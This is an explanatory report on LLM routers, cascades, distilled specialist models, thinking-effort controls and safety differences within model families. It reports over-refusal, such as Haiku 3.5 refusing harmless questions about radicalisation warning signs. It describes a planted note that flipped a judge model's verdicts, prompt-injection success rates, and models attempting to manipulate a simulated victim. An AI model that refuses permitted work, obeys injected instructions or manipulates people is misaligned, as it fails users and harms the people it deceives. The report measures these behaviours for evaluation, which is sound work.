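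A router that sees only the request may be unable to close even a real gap. Chen trained three routers on the mix of easier benchmarks, and the best captured 9% of the possible gain, though the uncertainty range included both a loss and half of the possible gain. GPT-5-mini, which chose models from a description of their strengths, sent every request to the best single model. Chen trained no routers on the harder tests, where the possible gain was larger.

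Lu and colleagues provide stronger evidence of this limit. They increased the training data from 23,000 to 302,000 requests, used a larger network to process them, and trained that network specifically for routing. Accuracy rose by 1.24 points on average, but the routers remained 13.3 points below the oracle. Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers part of a model's answer as well as the request, which would make routing more like a cascade. On present evidence, much of the gap is real, but routers can learn little from the request alone about which model to choose.

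### What sellers report

Companies that sell routers emphasise savings more than accuracy. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), Cloudflare's router scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was about ten percentage points lower than Claude Opus 5.5's, and it cost a third as much.

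Whether this is a good result depends on what a cheaper model would have achieved. At Anthropic's list prices, Haiku 5.5 costs a fortieth as much as Opus 5.5. If all requests are equally long, sending a random 32% to Opus and the rest to Haiku would also cost a third as much as using Opus alone. The success rate of this random mix would be below Opus's by 68% of the gap between the two models. If that gap is less than 15 points, the random mix would do better than a router that loses ten points.

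The bank also has to estimate what each additional failed answer costs it. For requests of the size in the earlier cost table, Opus costs 1.8 cents per request, and the router would save 1.2 cents of that. One additional request in ten would fail, so the bank would save 12 cents for each additional failure, which is too little if a failed answer leads to a phone call with an employee.

*Best LLM Routers In 2026* (Srivastava, 2026) collects similar claims from other sellers. It ranks ML.ai Code, a coding assistant from Srivastava's own employer, first, with a claimed saving of 30% to 45%. The assistant solved 86% of 50 software tasks, compared with 58% for a leading model. But the assistant could run tests and retry, while the other model had one attempt, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of routing from that of retrying. Srivastava acknowledges that the result is preliminary and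 that no independent benchmark exists.

Some of the figures that Srivastava cites are less favorable to routers. In one measurement from Microsoft's user community, Microsoft's router saved 4.5% in its balanced mode, 4.7% in cost mode and 14.2% in quality mode. The quality mode unexpectedly saved the most, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the requests tested. LiteLLM, which makes gateway software, examined follow-up messages such as "Yes, go ahead". Its classifier rated 66% of them simple when it saw no earlier messages, but only 30% when it saw two earlier turns. With the added context, the cost per thousand requests rose from $2.87 to about $6.50, so part of the original saving had come from rating messages as simpler than they were.

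### How both can be right

Sellers and researchers often measure different things. A seller can report how much a router saves compared with an expensive model, while a researcher may ask whether it is more accurate than the best model. CodeRouterBench shows how much the results can differ. On short tasks, the logistic-regression router cost 78% less than always using Opus and was 3.4 points more accurate, but on agentic tasks it solved about a third as many as Opus. A seller could truthfully advertise the short-task result to customers who would use the router for agentic tasks.

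An operator could test both claims on its own traffic. The bank, for example, would collect real requests, run each one several times on every model, and check the answers against known outcomes. It would choose the best single model and adjust the router using one month's requests, then compare the two on the next month's. The comparison should also include cheaper single models and random mixes of models that cost as much as the router. The bank should keep one type of request out of the router's training data. It should also use actual bills, because the costs in CodeRouterBench leave out discounts for stored input, which can be lost when switching models.

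Running 1,000 requests five times each on Haiku, Sonnet and Fable would cost about $230 at the prices in the earlier cost table. Checking the 15,000 answers would probably cost much more, especially if employees had to read them.

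## Small specialist models, how they are made and used

Routers and cascades choose among the models an operator already has. An operator with many requests of one kind can also add a specialist model, trained only for that task. The usual method is *distillation*, which trains a small model, the *student*, on the outputs of a larger one, the *teacher*. If thousands of the bank's customers ask about double charges every week and Fable answers them well, Fable's past answers can serve as training data for a much cheaper model.

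### From recorded requests to a task model

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA describe how to make small specialist models from a large model's records. The operator records the large model's requests and answers, removes personal data, and groups similar requests to find recurring tasks. It then trains a small model for each task and repeats the cycle as new data arrive. They suggest collecting 10,000 to 100,000 examples.

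*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) describes a similar approach for home-care agencies. To fill a shift, the system prompts GPT-5.4-nano separately for a yes or no on each carer, up to 1,000 times per shift.

1. Wang first settled the teacher's instructions, because changing a prompt takes minutes and retraining a model takes days or weeks. An early version approved only 2 of 49 carers, and a one-line change raised this to 40.
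2. The system recorded every decision, and Wang rebuilt the exact prompt behind each one.
3. Wang dropped rejections that gave no firm conflict as the reason, and removed duplicates. This left 11,621 examples for training and 1,604 for testing.
4. Wang trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).
5. Wang compared them with the teacher on 880 test cases. A professional scheduler judged 192 of these without knowing which model had decided what.

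| Model | Unusable output | Accuracy by the scheduler's judgement | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano (teacher) | 0% | 86.6% | 7.1 s |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 23% | 70.5% | 14.9 s |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 12% | 79.7% | 2.6 s |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 0% | 88.8% | 2.9 s |

The last step would be to replace the teacher, which Wang had not yet done. All the results come from replaying stored prompts.

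The trained 8B model matched 91.3% of the teacher's recorded decisions. The teacher matched only 72.7% when run again on 150 of the same prompts. Wang suggests that the student may be more consistent, but consistency alone cannot explain the difference. If the teacher gives its more common answer with probability $p$, two runs agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 0.727 when $p$ is about 0.84. A student that always gave the more common answer would then match 84% of the recorded decisions, or less if $p$ varies between prompts. The recorded decisions must therefore have differed from the new ones in some other way. The filter in step 3 is a likely cause, since it removed the teacher's least justified rejections.

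The scheduler's judgement is better evidence. The student and teacher disagreed on 77 cases, and the scheduler sided with the student on 48. However, the student approved 27% of the carers the scheduler would have rejected, while the teacher approved 20%. The student did better overall because it wrongly rejected far fewer carers. An agency that worries most about sending an unsuitable carer might still prefer the teacher.

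An operator also needs a supplier's permission to train on its model's outputs. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) withheld part of their data because the supplier of one model they tested forbids customers from training a model to imitate it.

### Soft targets and generated text

In the classic form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2014, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as from the correct label. Suppose the teacher sorts the bank's messages and gives each possible label $i$ a raw score $z_i$. Its probabilities are

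$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where the *temperature* $T$ controls how evenly they spread. With scores of 4 for "dispute", 2 for "refund" and 0 for "lost card", the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% at $T=1$, and 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at $T=2$. These *soft targets* contain information that the label "dispute" lacks, namely that the message resembles a refund request more than a report of a lost card. A higher temperature gives the less likely labels more influence on training.

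If $q_i(T)$ are the student's probabilities and $y$ is the correct label, the loss is

$$(1-w)\,\big[-\log q_y(1)\big] + w\,T^2 \sum_i p_i(T)\,\log\frac{p_i(T)}{q_i(T)}.$$

The first term rewards predicting the correct label, and the second rewards matching the teacher. The weight $w$ balances them, and the factor $T^2$ keeps the second term from losing influence at high temperatures.

Most operators cannot use this loss with a rented teacher, because they see only its text. *Black-box* distillation, which *ExecTune* (2026) describes, uses just those outputs, though the copy can lose the teacher's safeguards. For a request $x$ and a teacher's answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the student minimises

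$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

This is the ordinary loss for training a language model, with the teacher's answer as the text to predict. The student learns which token the teacher chose, but not how likely the alternatives were. If the teacher answers with some randomness, the operator needs many samples to get the same information as soft targets at $T=1$. If the teacher always gives its most likely answer, the 11.7% for "refund" never appears in the training data.

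### Full copies and adapters

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on new examples, with answers written by people or by another model. A model fine-tuned on a larger model's answers is also a distilled model. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, so the operator has to store and run a separate copy for each task.

An *adapter* leaves the shared base model unchanged and adds a small correction. In the common method LoRA, a layer's table of numbers $W$ becomes

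$$W + BA,$$

where training changes only the two narrow tables $B$ and $A$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. $B$ could then have 8 columns and $A$ 8 rows, with 65,536 numbers between them, or 0.4% as many. One copy of the base model in memory can serve several tasks with different adapters. Wang's student is a distilled model, a fine-tuned one and an adapter at once.

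A single model may also learn all the tasks. Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026), in *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, compared these options at Dialpad, which sells business phone software. They fine-tuned 13 models on eight customer-support tasks, such as summarising a meeting or classifying how a call ended. On four public tasks, separate specialists scored only 1.2 points higher on average than one model trained on all four. On Dialpad's own tasks, the difference was at most 2.5 points in either direction for 12 of the 13 models. Fine-tuning mattered far more than the choice between specialists and a shared model. On classifying calls, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 49.8% to 84.4% as a specialist and to 85.7% as a model trained on all of Dialpad's tasks. A bank could get most of the benefit from one trained model and would not need a router to pick a specialist.

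### Where small models win and lose

A very small model can beat a large one at a task with fixed labels. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, trained models to identify relations in text, such as a person working for a company. They measured performance by F1, which penalises both missed and false relations and has a maximum of 1. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.69 over seven datasets and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.66, while a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters averaged 0.83.

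The large models received the list of allowed labels but no examples, and GPT-5.4 ran without reasoning. The small model had two examples in each prompt, but a trained 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.82 without any, so the examples do not explain the small model's lead. The small models had probably learned from training how each dataset applies its labels, which the large models had to infer. Better instructions for the large models might narrow the gap.

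Training on a whole subject is less reliable. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a version fine-tuned on medicine. The medical version did worse on medical jargon and was more overconfident about it. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) reports that fine-tuning improved models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on Italian medical text. But on datasets outside their training, they did worse than Qwen3-32B with four examples in its prompt.

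### When a specialist pays for itself

Let the general model cost $a$ per request. Suppose the specialist costs $F$ to build and lasts $m$ months before it needs retraining, while its server and maintenance cost $U$ a month. If the server can handle all the traffic, the specialist is cheaper once the monthly number of requests exceeds

$$N^* = \frac{F/m + U}{a}.$$

Suppose the bank spends $20,000 on engineers, checked examples and training. It rents a graphics processor at $2 an hour, or $1,460 a month, and spends another $1,000 a month on maintenance. The table uses the request size and prices from the earlier cost table. Its last column assumes each retraining costs as much as the first build.

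| General model replaced | Cost per 1,000 requests | Break-even per month, retraining yearly | Break-even per month, retraining quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.45 | 9.2 million | 20.3 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $9 | 459,000 | 1.0 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $36 | 115,000 | 254,000 |

The bank should therefore test Haiku on the task first. If Haiku is good enough, a specialist model will almost never save money, although privacy or speed might still justify one.

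Wang's teacher cost between $1.90 and $7.70 per thousand decisions, depending on how much of the prompt qualified for the discount on stored input. With the bank's fixed costs, the specialist would break even at 2.2 million decisions a month if the teacher cost $1.90 per thousand, or at 536,000 if it cost $7.70. Wang puts the student's cost at $0.19 to $0.38 per thousand, but this assumes a processor that is never idle and leaves out training and upkeep.

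### The case for small models in agents

Belcak and colleagues argue that small models are the future of agents. They call a model small if it runs on a common consumer device fast enough to serve one person, which in 2025 meant most models under 10 billion parameters. They think large models should still handle open conversation and difficult reasoning.

Belcak and colleagues first argue that small models are capable enough for most of an agent's work. They cite an 8-billion-parameter Salesforce model that beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling software tools. Critics reply that a large model of the same generation will always understand language better. Belcak and colleagues answer that an operator can fine-tune the small model or let it reason for longer, and that agents split hard problems into simple steps anyway.

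*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested this premise on a home-automation system that makes five kinds of model call. The best all-round local model, Gemma 4 26B, was statistically indistinguishable from Claude Sonnet 5 on four of them, including choosing which devices to switch. On the fifth, writing code, it scored 80% and Sonnet scored 100%. In a live test, local models handled everything except planning and code. This setup completed 39 of 43 tasks, as many as a large hosted model completed alone, for 28% of the fees, counting local calls as free. The system needed no router because the type of each call is always known before the call is made.

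This supports using cheap models more than using specialists, because none of the local models had been trained for its task. Average scores also did not show dangerous errors. Gemma 4 E2B, one of the smaller models, switched something on or off for 87% of requests involving devices the building did not have.

According to the second premise, small models suit agents better. An agent uses only a narrow part of a model's abilities, and its software requires answers in one exact format, which a small model can learn. The agent can call a different model at each step, and its logs can be used as training data. Wang's results only partly support the point about format. Training eliminated unusable output from the 8B model, but the 4B model still produced it in 12% of cases.

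The third premise is that small models are cheaper to run. Belcak and colleagues estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They accept that a specialist's server is harder to keep busy than a shared one and that staff cost money, and they consider it unresolved whether these costs outweigh the savings.

Falling prices have since weakened this premise. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) calculated that a $2,000 graphics card running Magistral Small would pay for itself within three months compared with the large commercial models of the time. The card can produce about 95 million tokens a month. That much output from Haiku 5.5 now costs $47.50, so a card that replaced Haiku would take three and a half years to pay for itself, even with free electricity.

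Belcak and colleagues also estimated the share of calls that specialists could take over in three open-source agents: 60% in MetaGPT, 40% in Open Operator and 70% in Cradle. They based these estimates on their own judgement of what each agent does and did not test them by replacing any models.

### Changing tasks and unfamiliar requests

A specialist model may need retraining when a bank changes its refund policy, whereas a general model may need only a new paragraph in its instructions. Brom and Weigang measured how many examples a specialist needs initially. They fine-tuned Laya, a small open model, to match Jev, a cheap commercial one. This took between 250 and 8,000 labelled examples, depending on the subject, but no number they tried was enough on LIAR2, a set of political claims to fact-check. They also tested a system that automatically determines when to retrain. When the data changed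 in a way that made the model worse, the system reacted late and did no better than retraining on a fixed schedule.

Retraining a model on new tasks can also make it worse at old ones. Laskar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on four tasks in sequence, and its accuracy on the first, recognising what a customer wants, fell from 99.5% to 25.9%. With adapters, accuracy on that task was still 78.6% at the end.

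Specialists can also fail badly on requests meant for another model. A Qwen3-8B model that Laskar and colleagues had trained to respond to chatbot requests scored 18 on answering questions from help articles, while the same model without that training scored 49. A router that picks the wrong specialist may therefore give the customer a useless answer, whereas sending a hard question to the wrong cost tier makes the answer somewhat worse.

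Some methods can reduce the damage that specialist training does to a model's other abilities. Averaging a specialist's parameters with those of its base model raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on Dialpad's other tasks by 16 points, without lowering its score on the task it was trained for. *Honest Small Decision Models for Finance* (2026) found that training on one financial dataset damaged a model's general ability to make decisions, while training on three together preserved it.

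An operator can also use a cascade to find what a specialist still has to learn. The system in *RouteNLP* (2026) groups the requests that the cheaper models escalated and trains those models on similar examples. It then readjusts the router and the thresholds, because the old settings no longer fit the retrained models. In an eight-week pilot with about 5,000 requests a day, costs fell by 58%.

### Specialists in ordinary services

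Some specialists are standard components because they do one fixed job for a large share of requests. When a customer phones the bank about the hotel, a speech model first turns the call into text, and a safety classifier may check the text. An *embedding model* then converts the question into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the system can compare lists to find perhaps 100 relevant help pages. A *reranker* compares each page with the question and puts the most relevant first. The router then picks a general model to write the answer.

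In September 2026 TypeSafe released Jev, a *decision model* that can do several of these jobs. A decision model returns probabilities for a set of possible answers and writes no text. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, suggests using Jev to detect spam, set priorities and rerank search results. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and output is free. Microsoft followed in October with a decision model for routing, classification and verification, according to Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*. By then a community index listed more than 170 decision models, as *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes. These models are only partly specialists, because they specialise in a form of answer but can handle many subjects.

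A decision model can also judge the answers in a cascade. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) had judges pick the best of 16 answers to questions with a known solution. When given a reference answer written by GPT-5.6, Jev chose a correct answer 90.8% of the time at half a cent per question. GPT-5.6 with reasoning did so 91.2% of the time at 8.3 cents. But some decision models are easy to manipulate. Subramanian inserted a note addressed to the judge into the wrong answer, which overturned 23% of Jev's correct verdicts, compared with none for the most robust model and 49% for the most vulnerable. A bank should test for this before letting such a model judge text that customers can influence.

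A router can be part of the small model itself. Luo and colleagues added an adapter and a simple scoring layer to a translation model with 0.6 billion parameters. Before translating a sentence, this model predicts how much an 8-billion-parameter model would improve the result. When the system sent the 30% of sentences with the largest predicted gains to the large model, the quality of their translations rose by 12.1 points on average, well short of the 19.5 points mentioned earlier for perfect choices.

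## One model with adjustable thinking effort in place of several models

Since 2025 the large laboratories have built *hybrid reasoning models*, single models that can either answer at once or reason at length first. The user, the developer or the model itself can set the *thinking effort*, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Effort control performs part of a router's function, and ChatGPT moved from a router to a hybrid model within a year.

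### ChatGPT's router in 2025

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT. GPT-5 comprised several models, chiefly a fast one, gpt-5-main, and a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), a router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". The router learned from users' behaviour and measured correctness. Smaller versions took over when a user reached a usage limit. OpenAI already planned to merge the models' abilities into a single model "in the near future".

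Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" on launch day because its router was down for part of the day, as Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported. In the longer statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman also promised to adjust when the router switched models and to show users which model was answering.

Five days after the launch, paying users could choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes, and the older GPT-4o was back in their menu. Some users had suspected OpenAI of using the router to send expensive requests to cheaper models, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. In September OpenAI let subscribers choose how long the reasoning model should think.

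On December 11, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. They now got the fast model unless they selected reasoning themselves. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT release notes* that it wanted to maximise choice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarised a WIRED report of other motives. A person familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Reasoning also costs OpenAI more. Soon after the launch, Altman had said that the router raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the $20 Plus plan.

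These figures show that the router gave reasoning to many people who had not been choosing it, but not how often the extra reasoning improved an answer. The claim about daily users comes from one unnamed source. If that claim is right, many of ChatGPT's free users apparently preferred the fast model, unlike in Mahmood's analysis, where users tend to prefer the better model and the provider the cheap one.

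### How one model learns two ways of answering

A hybrid model uses the same parameters whether or not it reasons first. Its input contains the request $x$ and a control signal $s$, such as "reasoning on" or "reasoning off". It then writes some reasoning $r$ and an answer $y$, with probability

$$p(r, y \mid x, s) = p(r \mid x, s)\; p(y \mid x, s, r).$$

When the signal is "off", $r$ is empty and the model goes straight to the answer.

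Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, was the first hybrid model from a major laboratory. Developers could switch on its "extended thinking" and limit the number of thinking tokens. Each token cost the same in both modes. Alibaba's Qwen3 followed in April, and Alibaba published how it had trained the larger versions.

1. The model learned from long worked solutions, and then from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This made it a reasoning model.
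2. Alibaba fine-tuned it on a mixture of answers with and without reasoning. A flag in the prompt marked which kind each example was. Examples without reasoning contained an empty reasoning block, so that both kinds had the same format.
3. More reinforcement learning improved general skills, including obedience to the flag.

The bank could therefore use one Qwen3 model for both opening hours and disputed payments, with its own software setting the flag.

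A *token budget* limits the reasoning from outside the model. In Qwen3's version, software counts the reasoning tokens. At the limit, it inserts a sentence saying that time is short, followed by the marker that ends the reasoning. The model then answers from what it has worked out so far. Alibaba had not trained Qwen3 on interrupted reasoning, and attributed the model's ability to answer this way to the mixed training in step 2.

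In July 2025 Alibaba gave up the hybrid design and released separate instant and reasoning versions of Qwen3, saying that separate training would give the best quality. The new versions scored higher than the hybrid, but Alibaba had also trained them further, so it is unclear how much the separation itself helped. The two modes might conflict because the same parameters have to produce a short, direct reply in one case and pages of trial and error in the other. Any conflict does not seem to be permanent, because Qwen3.5 again offered both modes in one model in 2026.

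### From budgets to effort levels

With a token budget, the developer has to guess how much reasoning a request needs. An *effort level* instead sets how readily the model spends tokens, and the model determines the amount for each request. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, for example, accept "low", "medium" or "high" in their instructions and were trained to reason for longer at higher levels.

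One way to train such levels is to reward the model by

$$\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \lambda_s\, n,$$

where $n$ is the number of reasoning tokens and $\lambda_s$ is a price per token that depends on the level $s$. Suppose 2,000 tokens of reasoning raise the chance of a right answer from 0.80 to 0.90. If low effort has a price of 0.0001 per token, the reasoning costs 0.20 and gains only 0.10, so the model learns to skip it. If high effort has a price of 0.00001, the reasoning costs 0.02 and the model learns to use it. The price plays the same part as the weight $\lambda$ in a router's objective, except that training has built the trade-off into the model.

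OpenAI's current thinking-effort scale runs from "none" through "minimal", "low", "medium", "high" and "xhigh" to "max", though each model accepts only some of these. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject "none", while the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra accepts it. At every level, the models use fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones.

Anthropic's *Effort* lists five effort levels, from "low" to "max", for all its current models. It describes effort as a signal about behaviour, not a strict budget, so even at low effort a model thinks about a hard enough problem. Developers can no longer switch thinking off on Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The model decides on each request whether to think, which Anthropic calls *adaptive thinking*. At low effort it skips thinking for simple tasks, and at high effort it thinks about most requests that would benefit, according to Anthropic's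 *Steering thinking*.

Google moved in the same direction. Gemini 2.5 took a token budget for thinking, and Gemini 3, released in November 2025, replaced it with a thinking level.

AWS's *Adaptive thinking* describes the model as judging the complexity of each request and deciding how much to think, which is close to what a router does. But a router decides from the request alone, whereas a hybrid model can start on a problem and continue if it turns out to be harder than it looked. In this respect it resembles a cascade, but it needs no separate judge and doesn't discard a first draft.

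The model can also stop too soon. Anthropic warns that on long agent tasks, Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check at low effort. Effort affects every token the model writes, including tool calls, so a bank that lowers it may get an answer based on fewer of the customer's records. Higher effort is not always worth the extra money either, since Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 reaches most of its ability at "high" and that "max" often adds only a little.

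### What effort changes and what it leaves alone

Let $a$ be a model's price per input token and $b$ its price per output token. A request then costs

$$a\, n_{\text{input}} + b\,(n_{\text{reasoning}} + n_{\text{answer}}),$$

because laboratories charge for reasoning tokens as output, even when the customer never sees them. Effort mainly changes $n_{\text{reasoning}}$. Routing can change every term, since another model has other prices and may write more or less.

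Suppose the bank's requests again have 2,000 input tokens and 500 answer tokens each, but 70% need no reasoning, 25% need 2,000 reasoning tokens and 5% need 10,000. The table uses the Claude prices from the earlier cost table and assumes that every model uses the same number of reasoning tokens on a given request.

| Design | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Fable, 10,000 reasoning tokens on every request | $436.00 |
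| Fable, reasoning adjusted to the request | $76.00 |
| Haiku for the easy 70%, Sonnet for the middle 25%, Fable for the hard 5%, reasoning adjusted | $29.37 |
| Sonnet, reasoning adjusted to the request | $19.00 |
| Haiku, reasoning adjusted to the request | $0.95 |

Adjusting the effort saves 83% compared with always reasoning at length. Adding a router that also picks the model cuts the remaining cost by 61%. Price differences between models therefore still matter when effort is adjustable. Even without any reasoning, a question about opening hours costs 80 times as much with Fable as with Haiku.

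However, Sonnet alone is cheaper than the three-model mix, because Fable's reasoning on the hardest 5% of requests makes up 68% of the mix's cost. Whether the bank needs Fable depends on how well Sonnet does with 10,000 reasoning tokens. A cheaper model that reasons for longer can compete with an expensive one that reasons briefly. Sonnet with 10,000 reasoning tokens costs 10.9 cents per request, and Fable with 2,000 costs 11.6 cents. But the customer would have to wait for about four times as many tokens from Sonnet.

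Reasoning cannot supply every ability. If a small model never learned a card network's rule on disputes, thinking for longer will not supply it, although it may lead the model to look it up. A larger model may have learned the rule in training. Routing to a different model also changes the tone, habits and handling of risky requests, because the models were trained differently. Some safety behaviour can also differ between effort levels of one model, as the next section describes.

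Changing effort disrupts a conversation less than changing models. Anthropic lets developers change the effort level between messages on many of its current models without losing the discount on stored input. Losing that discount made the switch from Fable to Sonnet expensive in the earlier example. OpenAI's newer models can also reuse their reasoning from earlier messages. The three GPT-5.6 models can use one another's reasoning, but OpenAI drops the reasoning when a developer switches to a different model family.

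Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the software company Anyscale, told Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, that an operator can upgrade one model in a pool without affecting the others. Upgrading a single hybrid model changes both its quick and its careful answers.

The amount of reasoning a given level produces can also change. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the thinking time of two ChatGPT settings because users preferred faster replies. It also shortened a third, "Extended", by mistake and restored it in early February. Anthropic lowered the default from "high" on Opus 5 to "medium" on Opus 5.5, so operators that had never set a level got less effort after upgrading. It also advises developers moving from Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5 to retest the levels, because the same level produces a different amount of thinking.

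Developers can also run into trouble when they set a hard limit on output to control the bill. Reasoning counts towards the limit, so a model can use up the whole allowance before it starts the answer, and the operator still pays. For first experiments, OpenAI recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens. At the output price of $50 per million tokens in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a request that used all 25,000 would cost $1.25, excluding the charge for input.

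### Which routing decisions remain

OpenAI carried out its plan to merge its models almost exactly a year after announcing it. On August 6, 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol began handling both instant answers and deeper reasoning for subscribers to Plus and to Pro, the most expensive plan. Users could now set the effort with a slider. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) says that raising the effort should no longer feel like switching to a model with a different tone. In September, OpenAI also ended automatic switching from instant answers to reasoning on these plans. ChatGPT can still switch for safety reasons, a separate use of routing discussed later.

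The hybrid model thus provides both quick answers and reasoned ones. In ChatGPT, the user now makes most of the choice between them with the slider, and the model adjusts its reasoning within the chosen level. Business plan customers who select instant answers can still let ChatGPT add thinking automatically, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

Choosing a cost tier remains separate from setting the thinking effort. In late November 2026, free and Go users got a Luna model, with or without the "Think" button. Subscribers on higher plans could use the newer GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 models at several thinking levels, and the most expensive option, GPT-6 Pro, ran on GPT-6 Astra. So customers' plans largely determine which tier they get, however difficult the question. Developers who buy access directly choose the tier themselves, and OpenAI tells them to pick Sol, Terra or Luna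 for their workload before setting the effort.

ChatGPT also still falls back to a weaker model, GPT-5.6 at medium effort, when subscribers to the $200 plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro. This switch depends on past use, so a hard question may go to the weaker model only because the subscriber asked it late in the week.

ChatGPT also still combines models with different specialties. Its voice mode runs on the GPT-Live models, which can listen and speak at the same time. Since September 2026, voice mode has also been able to call GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra when a question needs a search or harder reasoning. More thinking effort would not enable a text model to hold a spoken conversation. For some common factual questions, ChatGPT can return an answer it already has instead of reasoning again.

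Model tiers and effort levels overlap, so it is hard to choose one without considering the other. Anthropic advises developers who are considering Haiku 5.5 at its two highest effort levels to compare it with Sonnet 5.5 on quality, cost and speed. In October 2026 OpenAI changed a preset in ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks, so that some subscribers saw GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort in place of GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. A bank that routes among Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, with five effort levels each, has 15 options instead of three to compare for every request.

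## How refusals and other safety behaviour differ within a model family

The bank's 15 combinations of model and effort may also refuse different requests, even though Anthropic trained all three models. Laboratories test for such differences and publish some of the results in *system cards*, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks.

### Harm rate and over-refusal

To test refusals, a laboratory sends a model a list of harmful requests, and a grader, usually another language model, judges the answers. The *harm rate* is the share of these requests that get a harmful answer. A model that refuses everything has a harm rate of zero, so testers also need the *over-refusal rate*, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a teacher model, built to supply refusals for distillation, that refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Testers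 often measure over-refusal with harmless questions about sensitive subjects, where mistakes are most likely.

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Haiku 3.5 had the lowest harm rate of four models, at 0.28%. But it also refused 4.26% of harmless requests, about 200 times the rate of Haiku 4.5. For example, it refused to say which warning signs of radicalisation parents should know about.

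Neither rate measures how much damage a harmful answer could do. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models to deceive a simulated victim over several messages. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, both tried to do so in every conversation, but R1 scored 2.89 out of 5 for skill at manipulation and V3 scored 2.17.

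Results from different tests are also hard to compare, so a comparison of models in the same family is useful only if it uses the same test for all of them. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model avoided prohibited content in 65% of tests on threatening harassment. OpenAI had built these tests from cases that its models handled badly. It later estimated that 99.95% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers to prompts resembling ordinary traffic would comply with its harassment policy.

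### Siblings in the Claude family

The first table gives Anthropic's results from October 2025. *Prompt injection* is an attack that hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working. The last two columns give the share of attacks that succeeded without extra filters.

| Model | Harm rate | Over-refusal | Injection through email, chat and documents | Injection through files and commands |
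|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.62% | 0.02% | 7.5% | 6.6% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71% | 0.02% | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Opus 4.1 | 1.24% | 0.08% | – | – |
| Haiku 3.5 | 0.28% | 4.26% | 4.5% | 8.4% |

Opus 4.1, from the largest tier, had the highest harm rate. The difference between the harm rates of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 is within the margin of error. Some tests found Haiku more resistant to prompt injection, and others found Sonnet more resistant. Haiku was more cautious than Sonnet as a coding agent. It refused 69% of malicious requests, about the same as Sonnet's 67%, but it helped with only 89% of the permitted ones, compared with Sonnet's 98%.

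A year later, Anthropic (2026) published similar tests of newer models. Mythos 5.1 belongs to the tier above Opus.

| Model | Harmful coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused | Injection succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% | 7.1% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% | – |
| Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% | 1.0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% | – |

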